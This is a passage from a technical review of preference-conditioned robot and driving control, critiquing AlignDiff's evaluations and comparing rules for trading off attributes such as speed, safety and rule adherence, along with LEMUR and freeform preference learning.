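AlignDiff scores highest on every robot, though not by much on the humanoid. An area of 0.465 is hard to judge without the score of a policy that ignores the target, and it does not mean that the robot matched 46.5% of requests. If targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that always shows a strength of 0.5 is off by only 0.25 on average, and conditioned imitation may be doing little better than that.

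The reward-based method may also be weaker than necessary, because its policy is never trained to switch styles. Petitbois and colleagues trained an agent to do this and measured the share of time it spent in the requested style. On recordings in which a running robot changes style partway through, their method reached 79%, against 52% for conditioned imitation and 30% for a policy that ignored the request. For a simulated human body that starts lying down, the figures were 84%, 47% and 33%. They did not test a diffusion planner, and their agent aims for one category at a time, so their results can't be compared directly with AlignDiff's, but the results do suggest that a better reward-based method could close some of the gap.

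Dong and colleagues also tried to rebuild Guan and colleagues' original system on the walker. With scripted labels, the rebuilt version scored 0.293, the improved version 0.445 and AlignDiff 0.621. The comparison puts the original system at somewhat of a disadvantage. Guan and colleagues' code samples many whole runs from the policies that made the recordings and looks for the best one. In the rebuilt version, the robot chooses again at every step among those policies' actions, starting from random positions that many of the policies had never learned to handle.

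### What 424 people saw

The human evaluation is the best evidence for AlignDiff, because the judges had no part in training it. In Dong and colleagues' sorting test, people matched three shuffled five-second clips to the strengths 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Altogether, 424 people completed 2,160 questionnaires. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the three robots.

| Method | Scripted labels | Human labels |
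|---|---|---|
| Conditioned imitation | 9% | 9% |
| Sequence modelling | 37% | 21% |
| Reward-based learning | 30% | 25% |
| AlignDiff | 74% | 85% |

(The paper prints 7% for imitation with human labels, and 38% and 23% for sequence modelling, but those averages don't match its own figures for the three robots.)

Three clips can be put in six orders, so guessing would get about 17% of the sets right, or a third of the clips if the paper counts them individually. Conditioned imitation scored well below both, and got 0% on the hopping robot with human labels. People probably chose "None" on the questionnaire rather than consistently seeing the levels in reverse. This option let them decline to place a clip and could be used more than once. If 60% of the people who see no difference answer "None" and the rest guess, the expected score is about 7%.

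The low scores therefore mostly mean that the three clips looked alike. For AlignDiff, the "None" option hardly matters. Its 85% correct would mean that 82% of people could tell the clips apart if the rest had all guessed, or 85% if the rest had all answered "None".

Sorting clips is also an easy test because it checks only their order. People would sort clips with true strengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 just as correctly as clips at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, as long as they could see the difference. Clips can even be easy to sort because the robot fails at the lower strengths. When Dong and colleagues ask the humanoid for a humanness of 0.9, it walks on two legs. At 0.5 it moves on one leg, and at 0.1 it collapses and convulses. A user who asked for 0.5 might have hoped for a slightly stiff walk. And because each set varied only one attribute, the test can't show whether a robot asked to go faster also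 started to stoop.

To check for bias, Dong and colleagues compared men with women and people who had experience of AI with people who had none. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.82 and 0.89). Their conclusion that the questionnaire is unbiased and the experiment reliable does not follow, because a high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be equally compatible with a modest one. If there were 212 people in each group and individual accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the reported result would fit anything from a 5-point advantage for one group to a 6-point advantage for the other.

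More importantly, such a comparison would not reveal a bias that everyone shares. The instructions told all the judges to estimate speed from the movement of the floor pattern, so if the pattern were misleading, it would mislead men and women alike. A few sets of clips with known speeds, taken from recordings, would have been a better check.

### Changing targets and random recordings

Dong and colleagues also ran the walker for 800 steps and changed the requested speed and torso height every 200. They gave the requests in ordinary language, such as "Please move faster." A program compares each request with a stored list of instructions and picks the closest. An instruction to increase an attribute moves its target halfway to 1, and an instruction to decrease it halves the target. The speed targets were 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.3875, though the rule gives 0.4375 for the last.

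The rule is easy to understand but poor at settling on a value. Someone who wants a speed of 0.5 and alternates between "faster" and "slower" will bounce between about 0.33 and 0.67. Guan and colleagues' binary search would have converged on 0.5.

AlignDiff followed the changes quickly and closely, while the other methods moved in the right direction but did not reach the target values. Here the simulator measured the robot's actual speed and height, so this is stronger evidence than the matching score. The paper shows the result as curves and does not report an average error or how long the robot took to settle. In Dong and colleagues' videos, the baseline also reaches different torso heights eventually, but takes much longer.

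In another demonstration, a person steered the walker across gaps and past obstacles with commands such as "squat down" and "bigger stride". The walker had learned only from recordings of ordinary movement. The result is appealing, although the person decided when the walker should squat.

To test robustness, Dong and colleagues mixed random behaviour into the walker's recordings.

| Method | No random behaviour | 20% | 50% |
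|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned imitation | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.300 |
| Sequence modelling | 0.338 | 0.327 | 0.281 |
| Reward-based learning | 0.455 | 0.323 | 0.305 |
| AlignDiff | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.384 |

They conclude that AlignDiff is the most robust. It has the highest score in every column, but at 50% it has lost 39% of its original score, more than any other method, and its lead over the next best has shrunk from 0.18 to 0.08. Imitation barely changes, probably because its score was already low. A modest amount of junk in the recordings is evidently tolerable. The experiment tests poor behaviour in the recordings, not poor labelling, so it doesn't show what happens when annotators are careless.

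### One model steers and scores

The matching test uses the strength model to label the recordings that all four methods learn from, to pick AlignDiff's plans, and to grade the results. An error in the model can therefore raise AlignDiff's score.

Suppose a passenger asks for a safety of 0.7, and the planner generates ten turns whose true safety is 0.6. The strength model is slightly wrong about each, and its scores range from 0.5 to 0.7. The planner chooses the turn that scored 0.7. If the grader scores the finished turn the same way, the measured error is zero, but the real error is 0.1. The more turns the planner generates, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates. If the model gives slow turns high safety scores, the planner can reach the target score by creeping past the oncoming car only 0.8 m away.

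Imitation and sequence modelling do not search for high scores in this way, so using the same grader for all four methods favours those that do. The reward-based policy does search, but through a second model that may reproduce the grader's mistakes less exactly.

The human judgements make it unlikely that AlignDiff's lead is an artefact. When the methods learned from human labels, people sorted 94% of AlignDiff's walker clips correctly, against 59% for the reward-based policy, and the matching scores also ranked those two methods first and second. On the humanoid, AlignDiff's matching score is only 0.04 above that of sequence modelling, but people sorted 66% of AlignDiff's clips correctly and 28% of the other method's. AlignDiff's average matching score is higher with scripted labels (0.525) than with human ones (0.465), yet people sorted its clips more accurately when it had learned from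 human labels. Dong and colleagues suggest that scripted labels help because they contain no noise, but the two scores come from different strength models, so they aren't directly comparable. The human judgements are the better guide because only their scale stayed the same for both kinds of label.

### Which part does the work

AlignDiff guides its plans towards the target, then selects among them. Dong and colleagues tested the encoder, the number of tokens and the number of stages, but always used guidance and selection together. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 6,000 diffusion models on mazes and robot tasks and found that selection alone can beat guidance. Their best planner generates plans without guidance and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

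That may not carry over to unusual requests. If 1% of unguided plans resemble a fast and safe turn, a set of 50 plans will include at least one such plan only 39% of the time. Guidance should matter more for rarer requests, and running AlignDiff with each part switched off would show how much more.

Lu and colleagues also found that planners usually do better when they skip steps. If each row of a 32-row plan represented 0.4 seconds of driving, the plan would cover 12.8 seconds, enough for B's whole turn. But a car at 10 m/s travels 4 m between rows, so the plan could miss the moment when the gap is smallest.

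Planning is harder in traffic than in simulated walking because a plan for a left turn includes the oncoming car's movement as well as the agent's own. When a passenger asks for a fast and safe turn, the diffusion model may generate one in which the other driver brakes, because other drivers braked in the recorded turns that were both fast and safe. The strength model would rate this plan as fast and safe, but the real driver might not brake. A planner for traffic should therefore test each of its own manoeuvres against several possible reactions.

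### Testing whether behaviour follows the target

The simplest way to avoid relying on a shared grader is to measure behaviour independently. For the left turn, researchers can record the time and the closest distance from the simulator, then plot the requested safety against that distance in metres. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, chose fixed formulas for the same reason when they tested how well language models rewrite text as requested. With a learned judge, an apparent failure may be the judge's mistake.

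They also separate two kinds of error. Let $z_0$ be the starting point, $z^*$ the target and $\hat z$ the result. Miscalibration is the part of the error $z^* - \hat z$ along the requested change, divided by the size of that change. Side effects are the part of the error at right angles to the requested change, divided by the distance actually moved. Suppose a car has a speed of 0.4 and a safety of 0.6, and the passenger asks for a speed of 0.8 with the same safety. The car ends up with a speed of 0.7 and a safety of 0.3. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, and the side effect is $0.3/0.42 = 0.71$. The car is nearly as fast as requested, but much of the change was a loss of safety. Testers should measure safety even when the user has masked it.

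Task success should also be reported separately. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robot arms household tasks along with preferences about how to do them. Without special training, the strongest model completed 97.5% of tasks with a preference about movement, but its preference satisfaction was only 24%. *ALIGN* (2026) also reports task success separately from adherence to the requested condition, and improved both on two tasks with real robots.

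For attributes that no instrument can measure, such as humanness, researchers need judges who did not label the training data. Besides sorting clips, these judges could compare a clip made at a requested strength of 0.6 with recordings that score 0.5 and 0.7. If the scale is accurate, most judges should place the clip between the two recordings.

Testing a system on unseen targets requires planning before training. Researchers can remove every recorded turn that is both fast and safe, train the system, and then request such a turn. *MODULI* (2024) similarly tests a diffusion planner on data with missing preferences, and adds a component that shifts its plans towards those preferences. *PrefPI* (2026) steers policies beyond their initial behaviour in simulation and on real robots, but its success depends on how varied that behaviour was. Li and colleagues found that robots which had learned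 two preferences separately satisfied both together in only 25% of trials.

Chang and colleagues spread their targets evenly, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones, but they assume that every target is possible. For driving, a simulator can be searched for a turn that meets the request. If the search finds one, the planner is at fault for any failure. If a long search finds none, the request is probably impossible, and it is useful to examine what the system gives up. When a preference conflicted with the task in Li and colleagues' tests, the robot followed the task in 33% of trials, the preference in 29%, and neither in the other 37.5%.

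A planner like AlignDiff already computes how far its best plan is from the target, so it could at least show a warning when that distance is large and prompt the passenger to choose what to relax. Researchers could test this by mixing possible and impossible requests and counting how often the warning appears for each kind.

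## Deciding how attributes trade off: targets, weights and limits

When a request is impossible, the passenger has to give something up, and the strength model doesn't determine what. It scores clip A as fast and unsafe and clip B as slow and safe, but it doesn't rank them. Ranking them requires a rule for combining the attributes, and the choice of rule can determine whether the car passes an oncoming car at 0.8 m or at 4 m.

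### Four rules

$v_i(\tau)$ is the strength of turn $\tau$ on attribute $i$. The fitted strengths for speed, safety and rule adherence are (1, 0, 1) for A, (0, 1, 1) for B and (0.66, 0.66, 0) for C.

AlignDiff uses the target rule, which selects the turn with the smallest masked distance from the user's target, $\sum_i m_i \left(v_i(\tau) - v_i^*\right)^2$.

A weighted sum multiplies each strength by a weight and selects the highest total:

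$$\max_\tau \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\tau), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

A limit sets a minimum for one attribute and maximises another:

$$\max_\tau v_{\text{speed}}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_{\text{safety}}(\tau) \ge 0.6.$$

Under strict priority, the most important attribute decides and the next one only breaks ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it for policies: maximise the first reward, then maximise the second among the policies that already do so, and so on. For single turns, with safety first, rule adherence second and speed last, this means

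$$T_1 = \arg\max_{\tau} v_{\text{safety}}(\tau), \quad T_2 = \arg\max_{\tau \in T_1} v_{\text{rules}}(\tau), \quad T_3 = \arg\max_{\tau \in T_2} v_{\text{speed}}(\tau).$$

| Rule | Setting | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.5, 1, 1) | 1.12 away | 0.50 away | 1.07 away | B |
| Weighted sum | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.46 | B |
| Limit | Safety at least 0.6, then speed | Removed | Speed 0 | Speed 0.66 | C |
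| Strict priority | Safety, rules, speed | Safety 0 | Safety 1 | Safety 0.66 | B |

With this limit, the formula selects the car that crosses a solid line, because attributes left out of the formula don't affect the choice. A second limit, such as rule adherence of at least 0.9, would leave only B. Limits can also rule out every option, as on a street too narrow for any turn to reach a safety of 0.6. The designers need to decide in advance whether the car then waits or takes the safest turn available.

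Strict priority always gives an answer, even when every option is bad. But finely graded scores almost never tie, so in practice only the first attribute counts. A turn with a safety of 1.00 beats one with 0.99 even if it takes twice as long. The usual remedy is to treat all values above a threshold as equal. With a threshold of 0.6 on safety, B and C tie, and B then wins on rule adherence. If speed came second in the order, C would win.

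*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a priority system used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a list of rules drawn from law, ethics and local custom, with a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks each one and an order of priority. The order can leave some rules unranked against each other. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also allows this, and its example rules include keeping clear of pedestrians, staying in lane and obeying the speed limit. If a rulebook puts distance and lane keeping above speed but doesn't rank those two against each other, it doesn't rank A against C. It still selects B, which is at least as good as A and C on both distance and lane keeping.

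It is easy to apply a limit or a priority to finished turns, but harder to train a policy to respect one. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the equation does not apply to tasks with strict priorities. They describe earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, some of which never reach the goal. The claim about guarantees is too sweeping, since *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* includes convergence proofs for its own algorithms. Even so, the designer can't simply add a priority order to a standard learner.

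### The Pareto front and the turn that weights miss

Some turns are bad choices under any sensible priorities. One turn Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of turns that no other turn dominates. Clip D takes 9 seconds and passes 0.5 m from the oncoming car. Clip A is faster and leaves more room, so A dominates D if D obeys the same rules. The Government Analysis Function guide places this check before any weighting, so that people don't argue about options that nobody should choose. For an attribute like leg preference, where the ideal is in the middle, people have to score closeness to the ideal before checking for dominance.

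None of cars A, B, C and E dominates another. Car E takes 9 seconds to turn and passes 2.1 m away. Its speed and safety are both about 0.4 when calculated from seconds and metres, so suppose the strength model puts it at (0.45, 0.45, 1). If a passenger asks for (0.5, 0.5, 1), E is 0.07 from the target, while A and B are each 0.71 away and C is 1.03 away.

As before, no weighted sum ranks E above both A and B, because E's total never exceeds the average of theirs. Weights therefore give a passenger poor control over how the car drives. Suppose rule adherence has a weight of 0.3. Raising the weight on safety from 0.34 to 0.36, and lowering the weight on speed from 0.36 to 0.34, switches the choice from the near miss to the slowest turn, without selecting any turn in between. If speed and safety have equal weights, a law-abiding car scores highest until the weight on rule adherence falls below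 about 0.14, when the car that crosses the solid line scores highest instead.

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) shows the same jump in a small mathematical problem whose front curves inwards. A hundred runs with different weights produced only solutions at the two extremes. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proposes replacing the weighted sum with a Chebyshev rule (it uses the spelling Tchebycheff), which looks mainly at the worst attribute. Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, use the version

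$$s(v;\theta) = \min_i\, \theta_i v_i + \rho \sum_i \theta_i v_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are weights that add up to 1 and $\rho$ is a small positive number. If $\rho$ is small enough, every point on the Pareto front wins for some choice of $\theta$. With $\theta = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, and leaving out the small second term, E scores 0.18. A, B and C all score 0, because each has an attribute with a strength of 0.

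Astudillo and colleagues also collect feedback attribute by attribute. At each step, their program shows a few designs, and the user picks the best one for each objective. In one test, a simulated car had to follow another, and the objectives were lane keeping, speed tracking, heading and collision avoidance. After ten random queries, the program chose 100 more. The designs it showed covered the Pareto front better than those of a method that received one overall answer per query.

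The comparison favours separate answers in two ways. With four objectives, each query yields four separate answers but only one overall answer. A computer supplied all the answers, and the researchers deliberately made the overall ones inconsistent to imitate people struggling to combine conflicting goals. The experiment shows that separate answers can map the front, but it doesn't show that they do so with less effort.

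*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) combines separate preferences with limits by maximising one primary objective and turning the others into constraints. (Safe RLHF uses a limit similarly for chatbots.) The paper compares this method with three simpler uses of the same labels on two artificial two-objective problems. Training on one objective's labels ignored the other objective, training only on pairs where the two agreed left out every conflict, and training on a fixed combination led to one compromise. All three missed large parts of the Pareto front, while the constrained method came close to it.

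### Alternating between two turns

Defenders of weighted sums can reasonably reply that a car that turns like A half the time and like B the other half averages (0.5, 0.5, 1), which dominates E. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that if random mixing is allowed, the policies that weighted sums find are enough to build the whole Pareto front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning that it has no inward curves, so each point on the front can be recovered with some choice of weights.

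Even so, weights alone don't produce the mixture, because it is optimal only when speed and safety have equal weights, and then A and B are just as good. Somebody has to specify how often the car should turn in each way.

More importantly, the reply assumes that people care about averages. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring a policy when $u$ measures how satisfied someone is with a result:

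$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[v]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(v)\big].$$

The left-hand formula averages the results and then applies $u$ to the average. The right-hand formula applies $u$ to each result and then averages the values. They agree when $u$ is a weighted sum, but not in general. Suppose satisfaction equals the lower of speed and safety. The mixture of A and B scores 0.5 by the left-hand formula but 0 by the right-hand one, because every turn scores 0 on either speed or safety. E scores 0.45 by both.

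The appropriate formula depends on who bears the result. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a commuter with a relaxed employer can make up for a late day with an early one, but not if the employer fines every late arrival. A taxi company may likewise reasonably care only about the average journey time at the crossing. But each oncoming driver meets the car once, so a good average distance doesn't help the half who would get 0.8 m. Hayes and colleagues similarly rule out a random policy for operating a dam if it sometimes drains the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes are.

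Averaging strengths can also misrepresent the risk. Suppose, as before, that cars like A crash 20 times in 10,000 turns and cars like B crash twice, so the mixture crashes 11 times. Cars like E might crash only five times, since most of the danger may lie in the last metre or so, yet E's safety of 0.45 is below the mixture's average of 0.5. Strengths come from how often people agree about which car is safer, so a strength halfway between two others may not correspond to a crash rate halfway between theirs.

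Training can produce a mixture of behaviours even when nobody asks for one. A common way to enforce a limit is to add a penalty and adjust its weight during training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that one such method amounts to a weighted sum with changing weights. Suppose safety must be at least 0.4 and C is excluded for breaking the rules. The best single turn is then E. But if training maximises speed plus $\lambda$ times safety, A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1 and B when it is above 1, so the weight may hover around 1 while the car alternates between them. If 60% of turns are like A and 40% are like B, average safety is exactly 0.4, so the limit is met on average but broken on most turns. A specification should therefore state whether a limit applies to every turn or to the average.

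Mixing can produce a result people like, as one experiment found. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) asked 50 people to compare five simulated driving policies overall and on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk. One policy won the overall comparisons and also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. They then described acceptable results with two target sets, each specifying what share of people should prefer a policy on the various criteria, and computed the mixture closest to each set.

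In a second round, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. The favourite beat the first mixture, with 71% preferring it, but lost to the second, which 66% preferred. The second mixture used the runner-up about 65% of the time and the favourite 31%. It redrew the policy every 18 steps, so a single drive contained several styles.

Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the winning mixture. They tested two mixtures, and a win for either would have supported their hypothesis, so a simple correction doubles the p-value to 0.06. The result is suggestive evidence that weights can miss something people want. There is also evidence that a target can miss it, since most people liked the mixture from the other target set less than the existing policy.

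### What a weight of 0.5 means

The weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) indicate importance only relative to the range that each attribute covers in the dataset. The weight of 0.5 on safety is the value of moving from 0.8 m to 4 m, and the weight of 0.2 on speed is the value of cutting the turn from 11 seconds to 6. One extra metre is then worth about 0.16 and one second saved is worth 0.04, so the car should take up to 3.9 seconds longer for each extra metre. A passenger who says only that safety matters more than speed has not agreed to that figure.

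If the dataset changes, the same weights represent a different preference. Suppose a passenger's weights are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which give A a total of 0.6 and B a total of 0.7. Adding a clip of a collision, as in the earlier rescaling example, raises A's safety from 0 to 0.5. A's total rises to 0.8 while B's stays at 0.7, so A, the near miss, becomes the preferred turn. To keep the original preference, the weight on safety has to double relative to the others, because the range it covers has doubled.

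Hand-written rewards contain the same kind of exchange rate, though usually nobody has stated it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculates it for published reward functions by finding how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying safely where it is. For one of them, the rate was one collision every 110 m, so any policy that drove farther than that between crashes would score higher than not driving. Under the reward function of Yuan and colleagues, a policy that crashes on one turn in three scores the same as not driving, if only the points for arriving and for collisions are counted.

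A large penalty for crashing does not itself penalise near collisions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that rewards which penalise only collisions treat a near collision the same as safer driving, although several published rewards add a term for near collisions.

Asking people directly how important each attribute is doesn't help much. When Bhatia and colleagues did this, the average weights for their five criteria ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22. Individual answers may have varied more, but the averages show little except that people care about all five.

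Decision analysts prefer swing weighting, which asks about definite changes. For the left turn it would go like this:

1. Show the passenger an imaginary turn that is the worst in the dataset on everything: 11 seconds long, 0.8 m from the oncoming car, and over a solid line.
2. Ask which single attribute they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. Suppose they choose safety. That swing gets 100 points.
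3. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth by comparison. Suppose they give 60 points to obeying every rule and 40 to finishing in 6 seconds.
4. Divide by the total of 200. The weights are 0.2 for speed, 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for rule adherence.
5. Check the result with a concrete choice. These weights imply that an 11-second turn at 4 m and a 6-second turn at about 2.7 m are equally good if both obey the rules. If the passenger clearly prefers one, the points need changing.

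Showing passengers the clips at each end of the scale works better than describing them, because passengers don't know what a strength of 0.66 looks like. For humanness or smoothness, clips are the only way to show what the swing means. The method also shows when a weighted sum is the wrong rule. If the worst clip shows a collision and the passenger refuses to name any number of seconds that would make up for it, they want a limit.

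Varying the weights then shows whether the choice changes. With rule adherence fixed at 0.3, B wins as long as safety has a weight above 0.35, so a passenger who says 0.5 has plenty of room for error. This check works only for choosing among existing clips. Hayes and colleagues point out that when an agent trains on the weighted sum, doubling the weight on an attribute does not double how much of it the agent delivers. People should therefore see the behaviour their weights produce before they commit to them.

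### LEMUR: one reward model for each teacher

A developer can train several policies with different weights and let people choose among them, instead of fixing the weights in advance. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this without a hand-written reward, learning from several "teachers" with different preferences.

The agent first explores without a goal to collect varied behaviour. Each of the two teachers then compares pairs of segments, and a separate reward model learns from each teacher's answers with the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, six policies train at the same time, each maximising its own weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. The weights range from nearly all on one teacher to nearly all on the other. The policies share their recorded experience, and the program recalculates the recorded rewards whenever the reward models improve. The teachers keep comparing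 segments during training, and at the end each chooses the policy that suits them best.

LEMUR's teachers had different goals, and each judged only which segment was better overall, without comparing individual attributes. In the main experiments, each teacher was a program with fixed weights on several measurements. For a one-legged hopping robot, one teacher gave a weight of 0.8 to forward speed and 0.1 each to jump height and saving energy, while the other gave 0.3 to speed, 0.5 to height and 0.2 to saving energy. Drago and colleagues list LEMUR among methods that collect feedback on each objective, which is right only if each teacher counts as an objective.

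This limits what users can ask for. For example, one teacher might be a hurried commuter who weights speed, safety and rule adherence at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and another a nervous passenger who weights them at (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). A user can trade speed for safety by choosing any compromise between the two, but every compromise gives rule adherence a weight of 0.2. Someone who wants the car to be stricter about solid lines needs a new teacher who gives rule adherence more weight.

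Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a simulated lunar lander, the hopping robot, a running robot and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Two of the baselines merged the feedback. One trained a single reward model on all the labels, and the other trained separate reward models but then trained a single policy to maximise their average. Both made little progress on any task, while LEMUR came closest to the performance of an agent trained on the teachers' true goals.

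The gap is somewhat weaker evidence against merging than it appears, because LEMUR's reported result for each teacher is the best recent one among its six policies. The two teachers' results may come from different policies, while a baseline with one policy has to satisfy both teachers at once.

Averaging the teachers' weights can't by itself explain why the baseline failed. On the running robot, one teacher weighted speed and low effort at 0.6 and 0.4, and the other at 0.4 and 0.6. Their average, 0.5 for each, defines a sensible task, and two of LEMUR's own six policies start with almost exactly those weights. The shared recordings may explain much of the failure, since removing them hurt LEMUR more than removing any other component.

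A fairer comparison is with the method from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns several rewards at once but assumes a single teacher. Adikari and colleagues trained it on pooled labels and, on three of the four tasks, used the same six-policy training as for LEMUR. The table shows hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a set of policies covers. Higher is better, but values can't be compared across tasks.

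| Task | LEMUR | Pooled labels, several policies |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 11,000 ± 300 | 10,900 ± 600 |
| Hopping robot | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million |
| Running robot | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million |
| Closing a drawer | 2.4 ± 1.0 million | 3.0 ± 2.3 million |

LEMUR is clearly better than the pooled model on the hopping robot and indistinguishable from it on the rest. The hopping robot's teachers disagreed most, and the rankings from LEMUR's reward models correlated at 0.95 with those teachers' true scores, against 0.51 for the pooled model. On the running robot, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70. Keeping the teachers separate evidently matters much more when they want quite different things than when they nearly agree.

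The best result for compromise comes from a measure that scores each run for both teachers together and gives the less satisfied teacher twice the weight. On the running robot, LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886 on this measure, compared with 3,313 for the pooled method. As a shortcut, Adikari and colleagues also trained one policy for each teacher and averaged the two networks' parameters. An equal average did worse for both teachers than averages closer to either original policy, so averaging trained policies in this way does not blend their behaviour.

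Training the running robot normally took 3,900 answers per teacher, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. Flipping up to 15% of the labels did modest harm, and the method also worked with three and four teachers. The scripted teachers varied their weights slightly from question to question, and the program knew the exact weights behind each answer, which would be hard to reproduce with people. Without that knowledge, LEMUR still found compromises, but its scores were lower and more variable.

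A small test used two of the researchers as human teachers. One was instructed to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each judged 200 pairs of clips in under 30 minutes. A policy trained on only the first teacher's answers ran with long, bounding strides, and one trained on only the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Adikari and colleagues describe one of LEMUR's policies as balanced between the two, and show it in a series of images. They give no scores and had no outside judges, so the test shows little more than that the procedure runs on human answers. The instructions were close to single attributes, though. If one teacher answered only "which is faster?" and the other only "which uses less effort?", LEMUR would learn from attribute comparisons with no change to the algorithm.

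Six policies may not be necessary. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains one policy that takes the requested priorities as part of its input, and finds a Pareto front comparable to that of separate policies, one for each set of weights.

### Who should set the trade-off

A Pareto front offers several policies, and someone has to choose one. Hayes and colleagues object to leaving this choice to engineers, who then have to guess both what the decision makers want and how changing the reward will alter the agent's behaviour. An engineer who stops at the first acceptable policy can also miss better ones. Hayes and colleagues mention two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the objectives and found some better policies.

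Seeing the menu can also reveal that an attribute is missing. In another of their examples, a city trains a traffic controller to reduce total pollution, then looks at a map and finds high levels near a school. The city can fix this by splitting pollution into two objectives, which it could not do by adjusting the old weights.

For a car, the best test is probably who bears the consequences of a choice. A passenger who asks for a slower, smoother ride mostly gives up their own time, but one who asks for less distance from other cars saves time by putting an oncoming driver, who had no say, at risk. The attributes of the left turn might divide up as follows.

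| Decision | Who makes it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to other road users | Regulator | A limit on every turn, in metres, that depends on speed |
| Traffic rules and their exceptions | Regulator | Priority above speed and below avoiding a collision |
| Range of speeds and styles on offer | Developer | Limits that cover only behaviour the developer has tested |
| Speed and smoothness within that range | Passenger | A target, or "more" and "less" |

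Keeping a distance from other people, stopping at red lights and giving way to pedestrians should each have a fixed minimum that the mask cannot switch off. Passengers could ask for more distance than the minimum, but only up to a point, because a car that turns as slowly as B blocks the opposite lane for longer, which also affects other people.

The fixed limits should use measurements rather than learned strengths wherever possible. A safety strength of 0.6 corresponds to about 2.7 m in the present dataset, but would correspond to a different distance after the next batch of clips. A planner that searches for turns just above 0.6 will also tend to find turns whose safety the strength model overrates. If the limit is in metres, an inspector can check whether a recorded turn meets it with a ruler and a map.

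Rule adherence is the hardest attribute to place. If a broken-down van blocks the lane, the car may be right to cross a solid line to leave a cyclist more room, but a limit that forbids every crossing would leave it stuck behind the van. A priority order handles this better because it permits the crossing when a more important rule requires it. Passengers shouldn't be able to claim this exception just because they are late.

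## Letting annotators name the attributes in their own words

If the list of attributes for the left turn leaves out comfort, an annotator who notices a jerky stop can't record it. Adding comfort later requires new labels, a new output for the strength model and a longer target vector, so anything that uses the target must be retrained too. Torne and colleagues let annotators type in the attributes they notice. Their method, Freeform Preference Learning, trains one reward model for all the attributes annotators name.

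### From a typed word to a robot's action

An annotator watches two full runs of a robot side by side and types the attributes worth comparing, such as "speed" or "hygiene". For each attribute, the annotator picks the preferred run or marks the two as equivalent. Using full runs avoids comparing segments from different stages of a task, such as a robot reaching for a plate and a robot putting one down. Torne and colleagues drop the "equivalent" answers, so training does not push the scores of tied runs closer together.

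Annotators should choose the run they prefer on each attribute, even if the other run shows more of it. One of the names they typed was "jerky motion", so a high score on it should mean a smooth run. Likewise, a robot asked for a high score on "damage to environment" should break nothing. An annotator who misunderstands this and picks the jerkier run teaches the model the opposite.

The reward model is a vision-language model, which is a network pretrained on pictures and text. Its input is a question such as "What is the score for speed?", followed by pictures from two cameras, sampled at intervals through the run. It outputs a score at each sampled moment, and the sum is the run's strength on that attribute. If $l_k$ is the name of an attribute and $r(\tau \mid l_k)$ is the strength of run $\tau$ on it, the loss is

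$$L = -\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2)} \sum_{k=1}^{K_{12}} \log \sigma\big((2y_k - 1)\,[\,r(\tau_1 \mid l_k) - r(\tau_2 \mid l_k)\,]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $K_{12}$ is the number of attributes the annotator judged for that pair, and $y_k$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first run and 0 otherwise. The factor $2y_k - 1$ reverses the sign when the annotator preferred the second run. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from before, except that the attribute's name is now an input, so adding a name doesn't require adding an output.

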